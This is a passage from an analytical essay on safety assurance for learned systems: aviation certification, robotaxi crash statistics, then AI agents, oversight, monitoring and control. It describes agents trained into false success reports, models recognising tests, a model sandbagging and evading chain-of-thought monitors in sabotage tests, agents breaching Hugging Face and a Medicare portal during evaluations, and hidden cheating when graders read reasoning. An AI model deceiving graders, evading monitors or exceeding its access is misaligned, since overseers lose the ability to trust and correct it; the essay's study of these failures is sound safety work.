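Aviation regulators start from a much better safety record than carmakers do. According to the National Academies report, a person who took one jet flight every day at the 2022 level of risk could expect to fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Aviation's software standards achieve this partly by tracing every requirement to lines of code, but a trained network has no lines that correspond to "recognise a runway". The FAA's *Technical Discipline*, a page on the US regulator's research into machine learning, states that traditional design assurance cannot be relied on for such systems.

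The proposed replacement is often called learning assurance. Reviewers can't trace a requirement to the code, so they trace it to the data and the training process. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), expects requirements for a declared operating domain, controls on how developers selected and labelled the data, evidence that the data are representative, tests of robustness, and monitoring in service. For a runway detector, the developers would have to show that their images cover the runways, sun angles and visibility conditions pilots will encounter when using it.

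Developers can show that a data set covers each operating condition separately, but not every combination of conditions. Ten conditions with five settings each give nearly 10 million combinations, most of which will have no picture in the data set. Learning assurance can expose careless work, such as a data set with no wet runways. Like DO-178, it does not establish what failure rate good work will achieve.

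EASA grades applications by how much they leave to people. At Level 1 the system assists a person, at Level 2 it acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no real-time human intervention. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough unless that person has a workable role. It suggests that AI tools used in engineering or maintenance may not need qualification if someone independently verifies all their output. This is close to Bloomfield and Rushby's dependability view, because the confidence comes from checking the output.

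None of this was binding by the autumn of 2026. EASA published its first proposed rules, covering Levels 1 and 2, in November 2025. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded. A planned second proposal would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released draft guidance on Level 3 and on reinforcement learning for comment.

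The industry standard is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its main document is numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists it as a draft due at the end of December 2026. A companion study of reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

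In the United States, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates learned systems, which stay fixed in service, from learning systems, which keep changing. The agency is concerned that a learning system may adapt in ways that weaken its original safety, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. The MH-96 on the X-15 was a learning system in this sense, although it adjusted only its gains. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year US project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify these technologies with confidence.

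CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA's AI programme manager said a learned system for detecting other aircraft might be certified early in 2026. EASA's own account of its work that September does not mention such an approval.

### Learning from near misses

Dietterich argues that the design of a machine operating in an open world is never finished, whereas regulators have traditionally treated certification as the point at which it is. He adopts Leveson's view of safety as a control problem for whole organisations, and the disturbances he lists include budget cuts and staff reductions as well as unfamiliar objects on the road. At present, only people detect and correct for these disturbances, and he asks whether AI could help them.

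His programme begins with anomalies and near misses, because they can reveal a new kind of failure before it hurts anyone. Detecting them is difficult. In an experiment by Dietterich and Guyer, a network learned to recognise six kinds of object in small photographs and was then given pictures of four other kinds. It placed most of the unfamiliar pictures near the centre of its internal map, away from the six groups it knew, but it put many others inside those groups, where nothing marked them as new. A network learns features that distinguish its training examples from each other, and these may not distinguish a new object from the familiar ones. Models trained on much broader data do better, though Dietterich says that no method is guaranteed to detect everything new.

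A car's data can also fail to show a near miss. Suppose a car should stay at least two metres from pedestrians, and a pedestrian sees it coming and jumps clear. The car measures a gap of more than two metres and records no problem. Dietterich proposes calculating what would have happened if the pedestrian had not moved, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation. In April 2025 this was still a suggestion for a doctoral thesis. The calculation would need a good model of how pedestrians behave, since people routinely step back for cars that were going to stop anyway.

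After finding a fault, engineers have to work out which component caused it and what to change. Dietterich thinks the machine might safely make some repairs itself, such as marking a new hazard for its route planner to avoid, or preparing examples for retraining. Other faults will need a new design, so he wants companies to keep the whole design process "on standby" in case engineers need to revisit an earlier decision and redesign from there. Cruise did something like this when it changed its pull-over rule, but only after a serious accident. The slides offer no evidence that near misses would have given enough warning in such cases, and the Cruise accident seems to have been unusual enough that they might not have.

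### What the fleets have shown

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The death rate for American drivers was 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a fleet drives t miles without a death, the 95% upper confidence bound on its death rate is about 3/t per mile. It would therefore need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of American drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

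Waymo has now almost covered that distance. By its own count, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car by the end of June 2026. But Kalra and Paddock's figure applies only if there are no deaths. A single fatal crash, whoever caused it, would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers would take around 30 billion miles without a death, 110 times what Waymo has driven.

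Less serious crashes are common enough to compare. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper, covered 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash, with human benchmarks drawn from state mileage data and police-reported crashes. Waymo summarises the results as 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, regardless of fault.

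A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, is more useful because Waymo has a stake in such results. Streetsblog USA (2026) reported on the study in July. The rates below are from Auto Service World.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers in comparable areas | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that police would normally record | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% |
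| Those causing injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |

The main objection to the top row is that operators of driverless cars have to report even minor bumps, while human drivers often report nothing. The researchers read hundreds of crash reports and kept only about 22% of the driverless incidents as serious enough to compare. If that share applies to Waymo, counting every incident would raise its rate to 5.8 per million miles, above the human figure. The result therefore depends on the researchers' judgement, but they would have had to keep about 70% of the incidents for the advantage to disappear. Identifying injuries takes less judgement, so the bottom row is stronger evidence.

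The reduction in all crashes also varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to 35% in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA suggests that differences in which crashes count as reportable may explain this. Performance could also differ between cities, and the comparison does not show which explanation is right.

Others object to the baseline because the human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and many people drive older cars than Waymo's. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers in new cars would probably show a smaller improvement. For a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, however, the average driver is closer to the one they would replace. Crash rates also exclude some harms. Bloomfield and Rushby mention dozens of reports from San Francisco of robotaxis getting in the way of emergency services.

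Even with these objections, Waymo's cars very likely injure people less often than human drivers do in the same places. This is the best evidence so far for the trustworthiness side, since an emergency brake is very unlikely to have achieved such reductions at intersections. The evidence is incomplete because the figures do not separate the effect of the learned parts from that of the safeguards around them. The figures also establish a rate of about one injury crash per 3.6 million miles, which is thousands of times higher than the rate of one death per 10 billion miles that the public may eventually demand.

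### What an update does to the record

All these totals also combine many versions of the software. Suppose a company's cars drive 275 million miles without a death, split equally among 50 successive versions. The latest version has driven only 5.5 million miles. On that distance alone, the 3/t rule excludes only death rates more than 50 times the human one.

Miles driven by earlier versions still count as evidence, because successive versions share most of their design and the company tests each one before release. But a small chance of a serious fault in an update can outweigh a very good record. If there is a 1% chance that the update contains a fault that kills someone every million miles, that alone adds an expected one death per 100 million miles, nearly as many as human drivers cause. Such a fault would soon be discovered once the fleet was using the update, but only after someone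 had died.

It is harder to tell what a change has affected in a learned component than in conventional code. When programmers change ten lines of conventional code, they can often show which functions the change could affect. Retraining a network may alter all its weights at once, so retraining that improves its recognition of cyclists may also make it worse at something nobody thought to retest.

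The cars nevertheless improve through updates. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which, under plausible assumptions, finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect. A company that follows Dietterich's advice will therefore tend to have safer cars but weaker statistical evidence about the version now on the road.

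A developer can release each update to a few cars first, then to more as the miles accumulate. Philip Koopman, who researches autonomous vehicle safety, objects to relying only on tests and experience to build confidence this way, because the earliest passengers bear the most risk. He accepts gradual release when engineers already have good reasons to trust the system, but they find it hard to give such reasons for a learned component.

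Most of the evidence for a conventional guard, such as the braking guard, remains valid after the controller it monitors is retrained. But if the guard also relies on learned perception, updating that perception puts the evidence for the guard in doubt as well.

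## AI agents and the limits of human correction, 2022 to 2026

A driverless car does one job on roads its developers have chosen, but a general-purpose AI agent will attempt almost anything a person can do at a computer, so its developers can't limit its operating conditions in the same way. Such agents grew out of chatbots like ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. They are built around a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text. A program around the model lets it search the web, run code and send commands to other systems, and the model reads the result of each step before choosing the next. The agent is therefore a feedback controller. When people try to correct it, it is also the system being controlled, which control engineers call the plant.

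People can correct an agent through training or during use. In training, developers score the model's attempts at tasks and adjust its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. During use, a person or a monitoring program watches the agent work and can block an action or stop the run. Training changes every copy of the next version, while a correction during use affects one run and must happen before the agent does damage.

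| Condition of feedback | Correction through training | Correction during use |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A score that stands in for what people want | The user's instructions and the developer's rules |
| Measurement | What reviewers and automatic graders notice | Logs, the agent's written reasoning, effects on other systems |
| Authority | Changing the weights | Blocking an action, stopping the run, withdrawing access |
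| Time | Before the next version goes into use | Before the action takes effect |
| Direction of effect | Training may remove a fault or only its visible signs | Stopping usually helps, but can leave a job half done |

### What training rewards

Suppose an agent has failed to repair a program and has to report back. Reviewers give 1 point for a convincing report of success, 0.4 for an honest admission of failure, and −1 for a false claim that they notice. If they notice a fraction q of false claims, a false claim earns on average

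(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q

which is more than 0.4 whenever q is below 0.3. Reviewers who notice a quarter of the false claims will therefore train the agent to make them, although every one of the reviewers wants honesty.

Raising the penalty to 5 points lowers the threshold to 0.1. But no penalty discourages a false claim that nobody notices, just as no loop gain could correct a speedometer that read high. The penalty might also make an agent more honest, or it might lead the agent to write false reports that are harder to spot. Either change can raise the agent's score, so developers can't tell from the score which has happened.

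Testing the finished model could provide an independent check. However, a capable model may notice signs that a task is a test, such as a company that doesn't exist, and behave better than usual. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Suppose a model misbehaves on a fraction m of ordinary tasks, recognises a fraction r of the tests, and behaves perfectly on those. The tests then show a misbehaviour rate of

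m × (1 − r)

Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time, except in tests it recognises, where it always behaves well. If it recognises 90% of the tests, its developers will measure a rate of 0.1%. Running ten times as many tests would only make them more confident in the wrong number. They would also struggle to tell whether retraining had worked, because a fall from 0.5% to 0.1% could mean either that the model misbehaves a fifth as often or that it used to recognise 50% of the tests and now recognises 90%.

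### Reading the model's reasoning

Monitors can also read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. This helps only if the text reveals what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability here means the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour, according to the definition quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*.

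Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to put such information there. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded detection while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no evidence that the model concealed reasoning in ordinary-looking text.

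OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned, meaning that it more reliably does what people intend. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks, monitoring flagged Astra for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. This could be because Astra misbehaved half as often, or because it misbehaved as often as Sol but monitoring caught half as large a share.

The second explanation is probably too pessimistic, because OpenAI's monitors cover an agent's actions as well as its chain of thought, but the flags alone are not enough to rule it out. Tomek Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a post quoted by The Stack that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now".

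### More code than people can check

A good measurement also needs someone with time to look at it, and software companies provide unusually clear evidence of this. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues normally review before they become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company met this goal in about ten months, by which time it was attributing around 90% of pull requests to AI in its own labels.

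Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human-written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Because the total grew so fast, these percentages show only part of the change. The counts below are calculated from these figures for every 100 pull requests at the start.

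| Pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person, with comments | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew ninefold, even though people commented on more pull requests than before. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

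When work arrives faster than reviewers can handle it, either the queue grows, which lengthens the delay in the feedback loop, or some changes go through unchecked, which opens the loop for those changes. This company mostly moved review to other AI programs, which covered 84% of pull requests by the end, up from about 19%. If the AI that reviews code tends to miss the same mistakes as the AI that writes it, as Knight and Leveson's programs failed on the same inputs, this review catches fewer mistakes than independent review with the same coverage would.

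He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. The bug-fix comparison was coarse, though, and none of these measures covers security holes or code that has become hard to maintain. Faults also lead to reversals only if someone discovers them. The study covers one company, which He and colleagues regard as unusually favourable to AI.

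AI-written changes at this company needed no more rounds of review than others, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by agents in popular public repositories. About 61% had no recorded review, and by its counts only 16% had a recorded review involving a person. Maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment, so the true share reviewed by a person is higher by an unknown amount.

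### How long correction took in two incidents

Two incidents in 2026 show roughly how long people take to learn what an agent has done. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* dates the attack to 11 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), gives the dates when Hugging Face disclosed the attack and when OpenAI recognised the agents as its own. OpenAI (2026) publicly attributed the attack to its agents in a statement on 21 July, five days after the disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) covers the reports that followed on 26 August.

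The other incident had begun earlier, on 19 June Australian time, when an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

| Incident | What happened | Days since the agents' action |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | 5 |
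| | OpenAI began investigating | 8 |
| | OpenAI recognised its own agents | 9 |
| | OpenAI took responsibility publicly | 10 |
| | OpenAI and outside reviewers published reports | 46 |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI had recorded the incident | 54 at most |
| | OpenAI emailed the responsible agency | 83 |
| | The agency saw the email | 84 |
| | The prime minister's office knew | 92 |

Hugging Face contained the attack before it knew who was responsible, so a victim's own defences can work much faster than correction by the developer. But OpenAI could not correct the agents behind the attack until it recognised them as its own.

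In the Medicare case, up to 54 days passed before OpenAI found the incident in a review of past runs, and another 29 passed before it told the agency. OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, so the harm seems to have been limited. As in Wiener's bottle factory, the delay came largely from the time information took to reach people.

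Under the earlier limit of about 1.44 doubling times, correction with a ten-day delay could barely control a fault that doubles every week. With an 84-day delay, the fault would have to take more than 58 days to double. Neither incident is known to have grown exponentially, so these figures give only a sense of scale. Two cases are also too few to establish a typical delay, especially because the record leaves out incidents that nobody has discovered.

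OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to cover full runs, including internal ones, so it may now find such incidents sooner. Both incidents began during its own evaluations. Design assurance relies on tests to find faults before a machine can hurt anyone, but testing an agent that can access the outside world can itself cause harm.

### Listing the ways control can fail

Engineers using STPA, Leveson's hazard analysis method, look for late corrections, among other failures. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to systems that contain AI. The analyst lists the losses to prevent, draws the control loops meant to prevent them, identifies how each control action could be unsafe, and looks for causes. The four kinds of unsafe action might look like this for the command to stop an agent.

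| Problem with the command | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when needed | An agent leaves its assigned task and nobody stops it |
| Someone gives it when not needed | A monitor stops an agent while it is moving records, leaving them split between two systems |
| It comes at the wrong time | The command arrives after the agent has sent a payment |
| It lasts the wrong length of time | Operators end a pause before anyone has fixed the fault |

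Barrett and colleagues expect the last two to be especially difficult because AI can act much faster than the people controlling it. In one of their examples, the operators of a kill switch assume that the agent shares their goals, but the agent has different goals and obeys commands only when they don't interfere with those goals. Such a switch might work in every drill, if the agent had nothing to lose by stopping, and then fail when it was needed. The operators have a wrong model of the agent, and this kind of problem is why Leveson included a model among the requirements for control.

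Operators can use the method to list this possibility, but not to determine whether it applies to their agent. Barrett and colleagues say that they do not try to solve alignment and that no hazard analysis is guaranteed to find every hazard. They cite a study by Simon Mylius in which STPA identified causes that less structured analysis could miss. This is better evidence than a good explanation after an accident, but Barrett and colleagues did not compare their framework with other structured methods.

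The detailed analysis covers people controlling a process that contains an AI. It leaves out systems of several interacting agents, like the one in the Hugging Face incident, and systems that modify themselves. Even so, if an analyst can't draw any control structure that would work, that is a reason not to build the system.

### Agents that change their own loop

In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) examine what happens when a controller can modify itself while running. They define autonomy as acting without outside intervention, and agency as authority over the parts of the control system itself. A thermostat is autonomous but has no agency in this sense. They describe five levels of agency, each including the powers of those below it.

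| Level | What the agent can change while it runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; it follows a fixed rule |
| 2 | Its own settings and memory |
| 3 | Which prepared strategy or tool it uses |
| 4 | How its parts are connected |
| 5 | Its goals and its own design |

The MH-96 on the X-15 was at Level 2 because it adjusted its own gain. Level 3 introduces the danger that rapid switching between two strategies can make the error grow, even if each strategy is stable when used alone.

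To see why, let V measure how far the plant is from where it should be. Each strategy has its own version of this measure, so a state that counts as nearly settled under one may count as far off under the other. Suppose V shrinks at a rate λ between switches, and a switch can multiply it by up to ν. If switches come T minutes apart, one full cycle multiplies V by at most

ν × e^(−λT)

and the loop is certain to settle if this is below 1, which means that

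T > ln(ν) / λ

Adapting the settings reduces λ, the rate at which V shrinks, and so does delay. For example, if a strategy shrinks V at a rate of 1 per minute, adaptation lowers that rate by 0.2, and each minute of delay lowers it by another 0.1. A switch in this example can also double V.

| Delay | Rate λ that remains | Shortest safe time between switches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.9 minutes |
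| 3 minutes | 0.5 | 1.4 minutes |
| 6 minutes | 0.2 | 3.5 minutes |
| 8 minutes or more | None | No guarantee at any interval |

Eslami and Yu call the original rate a stability budget. Changing goals and reconnecting parts also use it up. An agent can therefore pass separate tests of adaptation, switching and delay but fail when all three happen together. If different teams or agents are responsible for each, none can check the whole budget alone.

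In a simulation with two state variables, no adaptation and no delay, the formula required at least 1.30 seconds between switches. The system became unstable when switches were about 1.2 seconds apart, so the rule was only slightly too cautious here. The experimenters had written this system's equations themselves, but for an agent built on a language model, nobody knows how to calculate V or the costs. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that checking their assumptions may be difficult.

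The general theorem also has a technical flaw. It includes the agent's settings in V, but requires V to keep shrinking while those settings are held fixed. This is impossible unless the settings are zero, because they keep V above some minimum. The flaw seems repairable, since the same budget would follow if V measured only the plant and the agent's memory.

Even after this repair, the theorem would prove only that the system settles. An agent could replace its goal with a bad one and pursue that goal stably. Eslami and Yu say that designers must restrict which goals an agent may adopt, but this brings back the problem of specifying goals.

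### Watching for slower recovery

Even if nobody can calculate the budget, people might still notice when it is running out. A system close to instability usually recovers more slowly from small disturbances, even while its average performance looks normal. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether slower recovery could reveal damage to a drone without a model of the drone.

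Suppose a disturbance dies away at rate k and a sensor takes a reading every Δ seconds. Each deviation is then, apart from new noise,

e^(−kΔ) × the previous deviation

This factor is also the correlation between consecutive readings. With ten readings a second, a recovery rate of 1 per second gives a correlation of 0.905. If recovery becomes ten times slower, the correlation rises to 0.990, and the same noise produces swings about three times as large.

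The experimenters cut the tips off propeller blades and flew one drone 247 times with 0, 10 or 15% damage. At 10%, it still followed its course closely. It occasionally lost control at 15% in demanding conditions, and consistently did so at around 30%. The correlation between rotor speed readings rose with the damage, as predicted.

However, individual readings gave only a weak signal. A reading from a drone with 10% damage was higher than one from an undamaged drone 59% of the time, when chance would give 50%. At 15% damage the figure was 76%. An operator would need many readings to be confident of a change. Van Beers and colleagues point out that the signal does not show how close the system is to failure or what is wrong. The signal also has to be compared with one from a healthy system.

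They suggest using the method for aircraft, reactors and self-driving cars, but they did not test it on AI agents. A comparable test might interrupt an agent with something irrelevant and count the steps it takes to return to its task, then repeat this after each update. It could reveal an agent gradually losing track of its instructions. It probably would not reveal one that behaves well until it sees an opportunity to misbehave, because its recovery need not change beforehand. The operators also have to measure the right quantity. For example, in the cooling system with two channels and one thermometer, the average temperature would have given no warning.

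### Whether more feedback would help

AI safety researchers draw opposite conclusions from the same ideas about feedback. Some argue that engineers can't rely on trial and error for advanced AI, because that method works only when people can see a failure, survive it, and fix it permanently. A model can fail in ways its developers don't see, and training can change it so that an earlier check no longer works, much as bacteria become resistant to a drug.

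Others think the main danger is letting the system learn from its own results. They would restrict AI that can improve itself without human involvement, because a model that improves only when people retrain it lets those people use their judgement each time.

A third group argues that feedback is the only realistic hope. If AI systems improve themselves over many rounds, these researchers argue, small errors in their goals will accumulate, and no initial design could be precise enough to prevent this. They want developers to correct these errors between rounds of training, as spacecraft correct their course on the way to distant planets.

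The arithmetic supports the third group on initial precision. Suppose a fault in an AI system grows by 10% in each round. After 100 rounds without correction it is nearly 14,000 times as large, so keeping it below 1 unit means starting below 0.00007. Now suppose that developers measure the fault at the start of each round and, while it grows by 10%, remove 30% of the amount they saw. If their checks miss a share c of the fault, each round multiplies its size by

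1.1 − 0.3 × (1 − c)

| Share of the fault that the checks miss | Change per round | Size after 30 rounds, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | × 0.8 | 0.001 |
| One third | × 0.9 | 0.04 |
| Two thirds | × 1.0 | 1 |
| All | × 1.1 | 17 |

In this simple model, the checks can be quite poor and still work, as long as they catch more than a third of the fault. An imperfect view is therefore not enough to defeat correction, though the first group's argument might suggest that it is.

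That argument becomes much stronger if the hidden share grows. Suppose the checks miss 20% of the fault at first, and training against what they catch raises that share by two percentage points a round. The fault shrinks for 24 rounds and then grows, but the part developers can see keeps shrinking, so their measurements keep improving. Stronger correction would let developers tolerate a larger hidden share, but it might also make that share grow faster.

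The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether detection gets better or worse as models become more capable. OpenAI's findings on Astra are evidence that one important kind of monitoring gets worse. But the findings cover only two generations of models, mostly under instructions to evade, and OpenAI's other tests found that Astra behaved better. The findings don't establish that the hidden share is growing in ordinary use.

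Supporters of feedback reasonably answer the problem of delay by noting that developers can stop between rounds of training and check the model for as long as they need, because a stopped process doesn't get worse while they work. This would remove the time limit on correction through training, provided that the developers are willing to wait and the model can't act in the meantime. Pausing training doesn't help with an agent that is already working on other people's systems.

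Restricting closed loops is difficult in practice. An agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries again is a closed loop even if its weights never change. A rule against self-training would not cover that loop, while a rule against all closed loops would forbid most useful agents. Eslami and Yu's levels are a better basis for restrictions because they distinguish an agent that reacts to results from one that can rewrite its own goals.

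A more reasonable version of the proposal would require a person to approve each round of retraining. The value of this rule depends on what that person can see and how much time they have. At the company He and colleagues studied, people approved about three times as many changes without comment as before, and the rule could lead to the same kind of approval.

Feedback also needs a reasonable starting point. Like Kalman's controller with limited actuators, developers can recover only from faults within a certain range, and an AI system that already resists correction may be outside that range. Developers who plan to correct a system as it improves therefore have to establish before they start that it will accept correction.

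## Oversight proposed for agents that cannot be fully specified

Developers who plan to correct an agent need to know whether their safeguards provide control, which can prevent a failure, or oversight, which can only reveal it afterwards. Manheim and Homewood (2025) draw this distinction in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* and criticize laws and standards, including the European Union's AI Act, for relying on both without clearly specifying what either requires.

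### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood use "control" for measures that act before or while a system runs, such as programmed limits or requiring a person to approve each action. Oversight means reviewing what a system has done, or setting policy for the people who run it, through audits, accident reports or legal liability. It can help prevent failures, as when testers attack a model before release, but only if someone then uses a control to fix what the testers found. Control therefore covers design assurance and fast feedback, while oversight is mostly slow feedback.

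The distinction between oversight and control depends partly on where managers draw the system's boundary. An inspector who rejects faulty products at the end of a production line oversees the line, but is also part of the factory's control system. Manheim and Homewood let managers choose either description, as long as they document what the inspector is supposed to achieve and how.

| Method | What it needs | Where it fails |
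|---|---|---|
| Programmed limits | A fully specified environment and enough measurements of it | Situations nobody specified |
| A person who approves or stops actions | Attention, training, and time to understand each action | Systems too fast or too complicated to follow |
| Review that reverses mistakes | Detection while someone can still undo the damage | Irreversible harm |
| Review that only records failures | Honest reporting | Companies that hide failures or don't look for them |

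All oversight depends on detecting failures. Where overseers have no better measure, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. At the company He and colleagues studied, 68% of pull requests still got a human review. Suppose people review the same share of an agent's work and notice half the faults in what they review, and the company repairs nine-tenths of those in time. Oversight then deals with 0.68 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 31%, of the faults. Reviewing everything would raise this only to 45%.

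A method can also stop working when the machine's use changes. A self-driving car may rely on a passenger to take over in heavy rain. If its operator starts using it to drive children to school, nobody in the car can take over, even though the software hasn't changed.

Manheim and Homewood conclude that no existing oversight method is enough for some systems, such as those that act faster than people can respond and general-purpose agents with no set limits on their scope. They add that watching an AI change complex software in real time isn't meaningful oversight, because even the software's developers often don't understand what a change will do. Developers should therefore have to argue that their supervision is adequate for each risk, and saying that there is a human in the loop isn't enough. Manheim and Homewood reason from the prerequisites and report no tests, but their conclusion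 is hard to dispute for harm that nobody can foresee or undo.

### Proving safety beforehand

Programmed limits need a fully specified environment. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers try to supply one. The approach has three parts, which the cruise control can illustrate.

| Part | What it does | In the cruise control |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world | The equation linking speed to throttle and grade |
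| Safety specification | States mathematically which effects are acceptable | Within 1 mph of the set speed on grades up to 6% |
| Verifier | Produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model | The calculation that the shortfall is at most 0.94 mph |

In principle, nobody has to understand the neural network itself, because the verifier can check each plan the network produces, much as Sha's guard checked a sorted list. The method would give the system an explicit target. It would also remove the time limit on correction, since an agent would not act until its plan had passed the check.

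But the proof's guarantee depends on the world model being right. Suppose the proof shows that, under the model, a task has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm. If there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important, and a 10% chance of serious harm when it does, the real risk is about one in 1,000, and a stronger proof would hardly change it. For an agent that sends emails, the model would also have to predict what the recipients do next.

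Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals speculative. They consider it infeasible at present to understand AI well enough to avoid faults, so they prefer guards. They acknowledge that a guard also needs well-defined safety requirements to detect a failure. The difficulty of writing a specification is therefore a problem for their approach too, although a guard usually needs a much shorter one. For general-purpose AI they put more emphasis on recovering from failures, but they concede that this doesn't suit systems whose failure would be irreversible.

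Progress has been slow enough that in late 2025 Manheim and Homewood still described reliable world models with provable claims as something research might deliver. Until then, they wrote, no one can design controls that limit failures in systems with unconstrained scope. They cited an argument by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues that nobody should build fully autonomous general systems. Proving claims about a world model seems most promising where people have already specified the relevant world, as they have for a computer program or a circuit.

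### Arguing that a training run is safe

A developer who can't prove that an agent is safe can still argue that it is safe enough to deploy. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes such an argument as a safety case. For AI agents, waiting until deployment to make the first such argument is too late, because the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents both began during OpenAI's own evaluations. In August 2026 OpenAI tightened sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

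A safety case for a training run would have to support at least these claims:

1. The agent cannot reach outside systems from the training environment.
2. If it does reach them, monitors will notice.
3. Someone can stop the run before it does serious harm.
4. Training will not teach the agent to escape the monitors' notice.

A conventional safety case has no close equivalent to the last claim, because a model in training, unlike a boiler under inspection, changes in response to how it is graded. This is why developers try to keep the chain of thought away from graders, the programs that score the model's attempts.

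This example uses the same scores as the earlier one about false reports: 0.4 for admitting failure, 1 for apparent success and −1 for cheating that the grader notices. Here, the grader can notice cheating only by reading the agent's reasoning.

| What the agent does | Grader sees only the result | Grader also sees the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Admits failure | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 1 | −1 |
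| Cheats without writing it down | 1 | 1 |

When the grader sees only the result, training rewards cheating but gives the agent no reason to hide it, so a separate monitor can still find it in the reasoning. When the grader also sees the reasoning, the agent earns the most reward by cheating without revealing it there. The cheating then continues, but the developer can no longer detect it from the reasoning. If the agent can't cheat without working out the plan in writing, training against its reasoning might make it honest, but developers would struggle to tell honesty from hidden cheating.

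Keeping graders from seeing the chain of thought has proved difficult. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders had access to it during some of the training of recent OpenAI models, and that Anthropic has made the same mistake. OpenAI offered evidence that this had not damaged its ability to monitor the models, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. Still, a safety case that relies on this separation should include an automatic check that graders cannot see the chain of thought.

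Separation protects the measurement from only one kind of damage. OpenAI has found that its models increasingly reason about how people test and score them, which it calls metagaming. It considers metagaming harmless in itself, but a model would need it to evade monitoring, and OpenAI warns that such reasoning may not stay readable in the chain of thought.

### Catching misalignment and training again

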